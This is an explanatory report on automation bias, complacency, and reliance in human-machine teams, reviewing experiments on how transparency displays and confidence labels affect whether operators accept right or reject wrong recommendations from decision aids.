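# Human bias, machine transparency and the division of decisions in human-machine teams

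## What do bias, transparency and shared decisions mean here?

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and an automated system that contribute to the same task or decision. In many teams the machine is a decision aid, which recommends an answer or action while a person makes the final choice. Researchers study when people follow the machine's recommendations, when they should, and whether seeing how the machine produces its recommendations helps people choose.

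An operator might have to send one of two unmanned vehicles to search a stretch of coast. The vehicles differ in how soon they would arrive, how easily others could discover them and how much fuel they would burn. The importance of each factor depends on the mission, and conditions along the route, such as rain, can change the figures. A decision aid called the Recommender weighs these factors and proposes one vehicle as Plan A. The operator has 24 seconds to accept it or choose the other vehicle, Plan B. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, gave 73 students 150 missions of this kind, with a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked a relevant condition, miscalculated the effect of one, or both. Students could catch these errors by redoing every calculation, but the aid would then have been of little use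 to them.

*Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a National Academies study for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, favours the word "team" because it draws attention to how the roles of person and machine depend on each other. The word does not imply that the two are equals, and the study says the person should in general have authority over the AI system, for ethical as well as practical reasons.

### Bias, complacency and reliance

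Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including contradictory evidence. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Under this definition, the machine's answer replaces a search the person would otherwise have made.

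Automation bias can lead people to make commission errors, in which they follow wrong machine advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both in an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors. Participants acted on false alerts, and when the software failed to raise an alert, they missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition without software. Correct alerts, however, cut prescribing errors by 58.8%. The vehicle operator can make only commission errors, since the Recommender always proposes something. Omission errors arise with aids that give an alert only when they detect a problem, because people take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong.

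Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. Complacency may not show in the results straight away, because an operator who accepts ten recommendations that happen to be right without checking them has the same record as one who checked each of them.

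Over-reliance and under-reliance describe what a person did with a machine's advice. Over-reliance means accepting machine output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Human factors researchers often call these "misuse" and "disuse". Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. These terms apply regardless of why the person accepted or rejected the output. An operator may accept a bad recommendation out of automation bias, or may check it carefully and make the same mistake as the machine.

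### Two senses of transparency

Human factors research uses "transparency" in two nearly opposite senses, which *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) calls "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". Seeing-through means that the user stops noticing the machine. For example, a person steering a distant robot over a fast connection, with good feedback, can handle objects as if nothing stood in between. Seeing-into means that the user can see the machine's workings, and so can tell what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

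In this report, transparency means any information a person gets about what a system is doing and why, what it predicts will happen, and its level of confidence. One common model sorts much of this information into three levels. An explanation is a form of transparency that gives reasons for one output. For example, a label that gives the aid's confidence as 60% provides transparency but not an explanation.

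The vehicle task shows how seeing-into is supposed to help. In the low-transparency condition, the students saw only how heavily the Recommender weighted arrival time, discoverability and fuel. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each of the three, with bar graphs of its calculations. Symbols above the bars showed each condition the Recommender had taken into account, along with the amount it had added or subtracted. If it had left out rain on the route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph, so an attentive operator could spot the omission. In a tenth of the cases where the recommendation was right, Tatasciore and colleagues included an error too small to change which vehicle was better, so the operator had to both find errors and judge whether they mattered.

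### Reliance in 100 cases

Suppose an operator makes 100 choices between two options, and the aid recommends the right option in 80 of them. The operator accepts 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. With only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation means choosing the right option, which happens 6 times. The team therefore makes 76 + 6 = 82 correct choices. Of its 18 errors, 14 are cases of over-reliance and 4 of under-reliance.

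Whether 82 is a good score depends on the comparison. If the operator would have made 70 correct choices without the aid, the team shows augmentation, which means that the person does better with the machine than alone. It also shows synergy, which means that the team does better than either member alone, since the aid by itself scores 80. The National Academies committee set synergy as the standard when it wrote that an effective team performs beyond the level of either member. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, call the same standard "complementarity" and note that teams often miss it.

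If the designers then add transparency to the display, the operator may become better at telling right advice from wrong, accepting 78 of the right recommendations but only 8 of the wrong ones. The score then rises to 90. The fuller display may instead only make the aid more convincing, so that the operator accepts 79 of the right recommendations and 18 of the wrong ones. In that case the score falls to 81.

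| | Before | Better discrimination | More agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 76 | 78 | 79 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 14 | 8 | 18 |
| All recommendations accepted (of 100) | 90 | 86 | 97 |
| Correct final choices (of 100) | 82 | 90 | 81 |

The team with 81 still counts as a case of synergy, by a margin of one choice. But its operator now overrules the aid only three times in 100, and one of those three is a mistake.

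### Why agreement and trust are not enough

An agreement rate, the share of recommendations that people accept, is easy to collect, but it combines right and wrong acceptances, which need to be counted separately. Both raise the agreement rate, but accepting a right recommendation raises the score and accepting a wrong one lowers it. If 80 of 100 recommendations are right and an operator accepts 86, the score is 94 when those 86 include all 80 right ones and 6 wrong ones, but only 66 when they include 66 right ones and all 20 wrong ones. In the table, agreement happens to fall as discrimination improves, but it would also fall if the operator began to reject sound advice.

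The team's score can also mislead when considered alone. A warier operator might accept 60 of the 80 right recommendations and 6 of the 20 wrong ones, making 74 correct choices. If a new display makes this operator more willing to accept any recommendation, so that they accept 72 right and 11 wrong ones, the score rises to 81 even though the operator is no better at telling good advice from bad. Mishra and colleagues make this point about team accuracy in general, and their experiment shows a way around the problem. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. The system was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so their agreement was no help in deciding whether to accept the advice. Yet people who could see that the assessments agreed followed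 the system more. Since seeing the agreement could not have helped them tell good advice from bad, the natural interpretation is that it persuaded them.

Trust ratings measure the behaviour in question even less directly. Researchers usually collect them by asking participants to rate statements such as "I believe the Recommender is a competent performer" from 1 to 5. These ratings summarise a person's impression of the system but do not record which recommendations the person accepted. Both operators in the table could well report more trust after the change, one because the display made errors easy to find and the other because it looked thorough. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adds that trust can be higher or lower than reliance. People may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, and they may have to rely on one they do not much trust.

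### Separating discrimination from willingness to agree

Signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying yes-or-no judgements, provides a way to keep the two effects apart. It starts from two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts. (Many papers report the correct rejection rate instead, which is 1 − *F*.) With *z* as the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, the two measures are

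*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The first, *d′*, measures discrimination and grows as the two rates move apart. The second, *c*, measures the leaning towards yes or no, with more negative values meaning a greater readiness to agree. The operator in the table starts with *H* = 0.95 and *F* = 0.70, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1 and a *c* of about −1.1. Better discrimination doubles *d′* to 2.2 and changes *c* only slightly, to −0.9. More agreement lowers *c* to −1.8 and *d′* slightly, to 1.0.

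Real experiments have produced results similar to the second pattern, but milder. In the first of their two vehicle experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues found that high transparency raised the hit rate from 0.88 to 0.92 and lowered *c* from −0.30 to −0.48, with no reliable change in *d′*. However, each student saw only about ten wrong recommendations at each level of transparency, so the rejection rates are much less precise than the hit rates. The better the aid, the fewer chances researchers have to observe over-reliance.

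The two effects can also occur together. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) ran a similar task with 131 students and an aid that was right 75% of the time. High transparency raised *d′* from 1.81 to 2.15, but also moved *c* from −0.25 to −0.39. The students accepted more of the right recommendations but rejected about the same proportion of wrong ones (0.72 and 0.73). Better discrimination alone would have improved both rates, but the students' greater readiness to agree seems to have offset the expected gain in rejecting wrong ones. Trust ratings also rose, from 2.41 to 2.60, but nobody could have inferred these effects from the ratings.

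Separate rates for right and wrong advice still don't show what the person would have chosen without the advice. Many researchers therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, then let them revise their answer. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. With it, researchers can compute a switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their initial answer to adopt the AI's advice. Like the agreement rate, the switch fraction reveals little about appropriate reliance unless researchers calculate it separately for right and wrong advice.

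To illustrate the split, suppose that the 70 correct choices the operator in the example made alone consist of 58 in cases where the aid is right and 12 in cases where it is wrong, and that the operator never abandons an answer that the aid shares. The operator then switches from a wrong answer to a correct one in 18 of 22 cases, and from a correct answer to a wrong one in 6 of 12. The 18 corrections minus the 6 new errors account for the whole gain from 70 to 82. The operator also accepted 8 other wrong recommendations, which matched errors the operator had already made alone. Some researchers count these 8 as over-reliance and others don't, so two papers can report different amounts of over-reliance for identical behaviour.

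*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of split to ten datasets on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting fake videos. When the AI correctly contradicted people's judgement, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When it wrongly contradicted them, they kept their own answer in 80% of cases and gave way in about 20%. People could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well, and they were reluctant to change their minds in either case. In these data, people rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them, although over-reliance is the more familiar worry about automation.

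## Why do people rely on machines too much or too little?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for over-reliance and under-reliance. People may rely too much on a machine because they have too little attention to watch it while they do other work. They may also accept its answer to save effort, because seeing the answer pulled their own estimate towards it, or because they have come to trust the machine after a good record. People may rely too little on a machine because they react strongly to errors they have seen, because it gives false alarms, or because they are confident in their own judgement. Several of these causes can operate at once, but they lead to different predictions. For example, paying people for accuracy should help if they accept wrong advice merely to save effort, but it is less likely to help if they never noticed that the advice conflicted with a gauge.

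### Missed events and wrong instructions in simulated flight

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier and others, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took constant attention. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka told the students with the aid that it could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

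Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

The aid still helped overall. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students with the aid made 83.0 correct responses, compared with 71.9 for students without it. That gain of about 11 outweighed a loss of about six on the other 12 events, so the aided group made five more correct responses in total. They would have done even better if they had also kept watching the gauges.

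Both groups had the same joystick task, so a heavy workload can't by itself explain the missed events. The aid seems to have changed how closely people watched the gauges. Excessive trust doesn't obviously explain the students' over-reliance on the aid. After the session, they estimated that it had been right about 81 or 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, though noticing its errors may have lowered their estimates by the end.

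A person who follows a wrong instruction from an automated aid may not have looked at the gauge, may have looked without taking in the reading, or may have seen it and believed the aid instead. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots in simulated flights with "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace most of the dials. When the pilots described their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not been there. They may have relied on expectation instead of checking, and their own accounts of what they checked are weak evidence. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel that way.

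Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the aid didn't announce (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This may be because seeing an instruction can remind trained people to check it, but they get no such reminder when the aid misses an event.

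### Limited attention and the reliable machine

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and argued that attention plays a central role in both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The operator attends to whatever needs a response and neglects the automated process, which seems to be under control. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it and that training cannot prevent automation bias. However, the crew experiment suggests that training can at least reduce commission errors.

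Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, had described a more basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. These usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both. Even a motivated person can pay close attention for only about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Manual skills fade without use, yet operators take over in abnormal conditions, which call for more skill than usual. Operators who have not been controlling the process also need time to work out its current state. If the machine decides faster than a person can, or weighs more factors, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge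 concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

A more reliable machine is harder to supervise because the supervisor sees fewer errors. Suppose a supervisor reviews 50 cases a day. An aid that is right 80% of the time makes ten errors a day, which gives the supervisor a reason to stay alert and regular practice in recognising errors. An aid that is right 99.9% of the time makes one error in 20 working days. Suppose also that the supervisor catches 70% of the first aid's errors and none of the second's. Over 1,000 cases, 60 errors get past the supervisor with the first aid and only one with the second. The second aid is therefore far safer, although the supervisor contributes nothing to that safety.

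This also makes the problem hard to study, because each participant can experience a first failure only once. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues designed an experiment around that first failure, which came after people had repeatedly seen the automation work correctly. They distinguished failures where the machine gives wrong advice, which they linked to automation bias, from failures where it gives none, which they linked to complacency.

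Accident inquiries sometimes describe supervisors in the position that worried Bainbridge. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado jet and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. It recommended giving them more control over engagements. The operators' trust in the software fits automation bias, but the Board also criticised the system used to identify friendly aircraft and the way units shared information about the airspace. A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery's communications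 equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not check the wider air picture.

An inquiry of this kind can establish what a machine displayed, what other information the crew had and what their training had taught them to do, but not what the same crew would have done without the machine's classification. A careful crew with one minute and no outside information might also have fired. Because inquiries start from failures, they leave out the occasions when crews followed a correct classification or overruled a wrong one, so they cannot show how often operators rely too much on the machine.

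### Saving effort

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people accept wrong suggestions to avoid work. They gave 2,784 paid online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that the researchers had prepared but attributed to an AI system, and the worker marked it as correct or incorrect. Half the workers also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

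Workers who had to supply corrections marked fewer figures as incorrect. They accepted more of the wrong figures, as the effort explanation predicts, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but this difference disappeared after adjustment for workers' characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have made people more willing to agree without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. In their abstract, Beck and colleagues mention that workers accepted more wrong figures but not that they rejected fewer right ones, which makes the effect sound more harmful than it was.

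If people were mainly avoiding effort, a reward should have improved their work. Beck and colleagues offered half the workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and it had no meaningful effect. This was a weak test, because the bonus was worth only 7.5 pence to a worker with an average chance of winning, on top of a fee of £1.95.

Lack of knowledge explains many of the workers' errors better than lack of effort does. Workers caught 82% of misspelt figures, such as those with confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Someone who had misunderstood the rules might have missed these even with more effort. Every group in the experiment received suggestions, so the results can't show how many of the workers' errors the suggestions caused.

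### Anchoring on the machine's answer

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have seen, even if that number is wrong or irrelevant. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured anchoring and automation bias in 28 pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates on the screen. One method of DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage.

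Suppose an expert first estimates 20%, then sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. Researchers express the size of this shift as the weight of advice,

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

where *I* is the initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate. Here *w* is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. If the true value is 18%, the expert has also moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong one, which Rosbach and colleagues count as automation bias. An expert who moves from 40% to 50% after seeing an AI estimate of 60% gives the advice the same weight but crosses no threshold, so this case would show anchoring without automation bias.

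Experts abandoned a correct first estimate for the AI's wrong one in 38 of the 560 aided readings, or 7%. They replaced a wrong first estimate with the AI's correct one in 29. Yet with the AI's help, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second limit. An aid can thus make estimates more accurate on average without improving the decisions that depend on a threshold.

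In a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, their own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimates had a weight of 0.44. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually sensible, so a weight near one half does not by itself show bias. The experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although less far, and this is better evidence of bias.

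However, every expert made the unaided estimates first, and none repeated the task without the AI. People who judge the same image twice often give different answers. If the second answer is closer to the truth, it will also tend to be closer to any reasonably accurate AI estimate. Some of the 38 reversals, and part of the 0.44 weight, could therefore have appeared even if the experts had never seen the AI's estimates.

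The results under time pressure partly fit the attention explanation. The experts relied more on the AI when they had only ten seconds, with an average score of 0.54 compared with 0.48 on a version of the weight-of-advice measure that runs from 0 to 1. They abandoned correct estimates equally often, 19 times in each condition. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 otherwise. With only 19 cases in each condition, that difference is suggestive at most.

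More experienced pathology experts relied on the AI less. Dratsch and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 when they asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists classified about 20% correctly and the very experienced ones about 46%. The 7% in the pathology study looks much better than these results partly because Rosbach and colleagues divided by all aided readings, including those where the AI was right.

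Experience may protect people less against omission errors. In one of Mosier's later studies, experienced pilots were more prone to them than less experienced pilots. A radiologist who receives a wrong category can compare it with the image, but a pilot who receives no warning has to think to look for a problem.

### Trust, seen errors and false alarms

To test whether people learn to trust a machine from its record, Beck and colleagues made its first three suggestions either all right or all wrong. They found no difference in how workers treated the next seven. Three examples may be too few to change an opinion that people already hold. About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those with less favourable attitudes caught more of the wrong suggestions but also rejected more of the right ones, and they were more accurate overall. Since the researchers measured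 these attitudes and did not assign them, something else about the sceptical workers may explain their accuracy.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found that people bid less to use a generative AI tool when they had seen it make more errors. They showed 577 US adults the tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

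A participant who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid about $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. By comparison, people bid much too little for the most reliable tool and reacted too weakly to errors, lowering their bids by 6 cents when the expected winnings fell by 20. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their ability to do so. Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because mistakes on easy diagrams are more surprising. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25 respectively, but the difference was not statistically significant.

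Research on algorithm aversion describes a stronger reaction to errors. People tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it performs better than the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in 2015 after experiments in which people chose whether to tie a bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's, often their own. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. These findings do not conflict with those of Anthis and colleagues, whose participants decided how much the tool was worth and were not offered a human alternative. A person may value a tool moderately and still prefer to trust themselves.

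False alarms can also lead people to reject a machine's output. Suppose a monitoring system checks a piece of equipment 1,000 times, and a fault is present during one of those checks. If the system detects 95% of faults and wrongly sounds an alarm on 5% of normal checks, it will produce about 51 alarms, about 50 of them false. An operator who ignores every alarm will usually be right but will miss the fault. Designers often accept many false alarms because a missed fault does more harm than a false alarm, but the extra sensitivity doesn't help if operators stop responding.

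Operators who ignore alarms and operators who stop watching a reliable machine have both learned from the machine's past performance. What they learned is accurate on average but fails in the rare case that matters. A particular operator's behavior is still difficult to predict. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, point out that trust, workload and risk all affect whether people use automation, that these factors interact, and that individuals differ widely.

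### Confidence in one's own judgement

People also reject good advice when they have had no bad experience with the adviser. Besides the reluctance Berger and colleagues found, Rosbach and colleagues cite research on advice in general showing that people move their answers about 30% of the way towards the advice, when moving halfway would usually serve them better. This may be because people know the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's, and they may also overestimate how often they are right.

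According to Lee and Moray (1992), people's use of automation depends on the balance between their trust in it and their confidence in themselves. The pathology study offers some support for this. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, although the result was of borderline statistical significance. Experts who felt more confident during the aided readings relied on it more. The AI may have reassured them, or they may have felt confident because they had decided to agree with it.

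Self-confidence protects against over-reliance only if people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. A pathologist who is equally sure of every estimate and always gives the AI little weight will avoid some of its errors but also miss some of its corrections.

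## Does seeing how a machine reasons improve operators' decisions?

Designers add transparency so that operators can check a recommendation without redoing the whole task. If this works, operators should more often accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. In experiments, transparency has often helped people accept correct recommendations but has less often helped them reject wrong ones.

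### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments follow the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Situation awareness, in the standard definition by the engineer Mica Endsley, means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. A pilot might notice that fuel is low, understand that it won't cover the planned route, and foresee having to land somewhere else. The model sorts information about a machine in a similar way.

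Level 1 covers what the machine is doing, including its current state, its goals and the action it proposes. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind that action. Level 3 adds the outcome the machine predicts and how uncertain the prediction is.

Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a display of this kind for a simulated robot that travels with a team of soldiers. At Level 1, a battery symbol shows the robot's state and a numbered icon on the map shows the waypoint it is heading for. At Level 2, a clock symbol shows that its priority is to save time. At Level 3, a red box beside the clock shows that it predicts a loss of time, and a light red border around an event shows that its information about the event is uncertain. The waypoint alone shows where the robot is going, but the clock and the red box also show that it predicts a delay even though its priority is to save time, which is a reason to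 look at the route again.

Researchers usually add the levels cumulatively, so high-transparency displays differ from low-transparency ones in several ways at once. Researchers also differ in how they assign information to levels. In the vehicle-selection task, the low-transparency display corresponds roughly to Level 1. Researchers count the Recommender's final scores for each vehicle as Level 2, and its calculations of how rain and other conditions would change those scores as Level 3. The vehicle displays don't normally include uncertainty.

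### Judging proposals, supervising and monitoring

A 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work that met its criteria, the oldest from 2014. About half concerned military tasks. In six studies people judged a machine's proposals, in five they supervised a machine and stepped in when necessary, and in six they only monitored it. The overall trend favoured transparency.

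Transparency helped most clearly when people judged a machine's proposals. Three studies found that people with more transparent displays accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones, while one found no such effect. None of these studies found a higher workload. People who supervised automation also tended to respond faster and perform better with more transparency, usually with the same or lower workload. Results were unclear for people who only monitored automation. Only one of the six monitoring studies measured situation awareness, workload and performance together, and it found no effect on any of them. Its participants had little to do except watch, so understanding the machine better could do little to improve their performance.

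The review counts the studies that found an effect, but van de Merwe and colleagues could not calculate the average size of the effect because the studies reported their statistics too differently to combine. Twelve of the 17 studies tested students or other non-experts, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. One study measured situation awareness in two ways, and found that transparency improved participants' answers to questions about the situation but not their ratings of their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

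In one of the few studies with experts, Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear power plant operators and found both good and bad results. In the first two, automation controlled individual plant components. The more transparent displays showed the automation's activity next to the components it controlled, and operators also had detailed displays for particular controllers and spoken messages about what the automation was doing. With this information, operators responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations from normal operation, achieved more of their goals and reported a lower workload. In the second experiment, they also reported better situation awareness, but only when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

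In the third experiment, a single automated agent started up the whole plant. Two extra displays showed which step it was on, what it had already done and whether there were any alerts. Operators with these displays were no better at reaching their goals, and their workload and situation awareness did not change. They also detected fewer deviations and checked plant information less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant. However, Skraaning and Jamieson had changed both the kind of automation and where operators found information about it, so the experiments can't show which change removed the benefit.

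Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis, which combined results from separate experiments, was inconclusive about whether transparency improves performance on average. However, Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens as evidence that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate. Gains in some tasks can offset losses in others, so transparency may still affect performance even when the average result is inconclusive. But designers can't assume that a more transparent display will help.

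### More right advice accepted, but no more wrong advice rejected

Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has used versions of the vehicle task in a series of experiments, changing one or two conditions at a time. These experiments are easier to compare than studies of different machines, and most of them analyze right and wrong recommendations separately.

In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues combined six of the group's experiments. On average, high transparency raised the hit rate (the share of right recommendations that people accepted) and *d′*, which measures how well people told right recommendations from wrong ones. It also led to faster correct decisions, lower workload and higher trust, and made people more ready to agree. It did not change the share of wrong recommendations that people rejected. Transparency therefore did more than raise agreement, but discrimination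 improved only because people accepted more of the right recommendations.

In the 2024 experiment, students rejected nearly the same share of wrong recommendations with both displays, and a shortage of them probably doesn't explain this. Each of the 131 students saw 25 wrong recommendations with each display, and with 3,275 judgements per display, a large benefit would have been hard to miss. The hit rate rose from 0.86 to 0.91. With an aid that is right in 75 of 100 cases, this means about four more correct decisions, almost all of them on right recommendations that people would otherwise have rejected. People still accept about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations with either display.

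A table in the original article swapped these two hit rates. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2025), in *Correction*, assigned 0.86 to low transparency and 0.91 to high. The correction identifies the figures only by their values, but they fit the hit rates. The text of the original article already reported a higher hit rate with high transparency, so the conclusions stand.

At least one earlier experiment had a worse result. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that more transparency made people more inclined to agree with advice, less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling right advice from wrong. The combined analysis does not seem to include this result, since people got better at telling the two apart in all four of the earlier experiments it covers. The analysis may therefore be somewhat too favourable.

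#### When the aid is less reliable

Transparency might help most when an aid makes many mistakes, because people then have more reason to look for them. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people an aid that worked without error on either 65% or 90% of 120 missions. One display showed the aid's final scores for each vehicle. A fuller display also showed which conditions the aid had considered and how much each had changed the scores. Participants chose a vehicle and judged whether the aid's information was accurate. Gegoff and colleagues counted a hit only when someone accepted a correct recommendation and also judged the information correctly.

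The fuller display raised the hit rate from 0.88 to 0.94. With the plainer display, people had fewer hits when the aid was less reliable, but with the fuller one, reliability made no significant difference. The extra information seems to have countered under-reliance on the less reliable aid. But a hit was strictly defined, so some of the gain may have come from better judgements about the information rather than from accepting more correct recommendations.

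The fuller display had no significant effect on how often people rejected wrong recommendations, and this did not clearly depend on the aid's reliability. So there was no good evidence that transparency helped them do so, even when the aid made errors on about a third of missions. Tatasciore and colleagues later cited the experiment as showing that it did, but Gegoff and colleagues reported no test that supports this.

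People with the fuller display rejected 76% of the less reliable aid's wrong recommendations but only 65% of the more reliable aid's. People with the plainer display did about as well with the more reliable aid, rejecting 67%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the fuller display less closely when the aid was usually right. They did make correct decisions faster with the more reliable aid, averaging 13.5 seconds compared with 18.0. But the researchers did not track where people looked, so some participants may have looked at the information and missed the error.

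#### When mistakes cost more

Greater transparency did not make decisions more accurate in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), where participants made some decisions with more money at stake than others. They could pay to check the aid's advice with a calculator. When the stakes were high, they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. Greater transparency made them check less often, and they no longer took extra time over high-stakes decisions.

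Loft and colleagues count reduced checking as a benefit. If the display gave people what they would otherwise have worked out on the calculator, they saved money and time without losing accuracy. But people would also check less if the display merely looked thorough, and they could then miss errors it failed to reveal. The unchanged accuracy suggests that checking less did little harm in this experiment, but it does not show that people had examined the reasoning.

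Higher stakes may not reliably make people more careful either. In the first of their 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues also cut participants' bonuses more for mistakes on high-risk missions, but risk had no effect on accuracy or on how often people asked for more information. In other experiments in the series, participants had a second task or less time. Transparency again improved discrimination, mostly by raising the hit rate, but did not make up for the accuracy people lost to the second task or time pressure.

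### Adding the machine's confidence

A display can also show how confident the machine is in each recommendation, which could help people decide when to look closely at its reasoning. In their 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues showed 67 of the 131 students a label with each recommendation, either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They told these students that the labels meant 90% and 60% confident, respectively. The labels matched the aid's actual accuracy, and each appeared on half the missions.

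Overall, students who saw the labels did no better than those who didn't, though they did pay attention to them. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more recommendations, both wrong and right. The labels changed how readily students agreed with the aid, but students told right recommendations from wrong ones about equally well under both labels. High transparency did not change this pattern, so there was no sign that a low-confidence label led students to make better use of the graphs.

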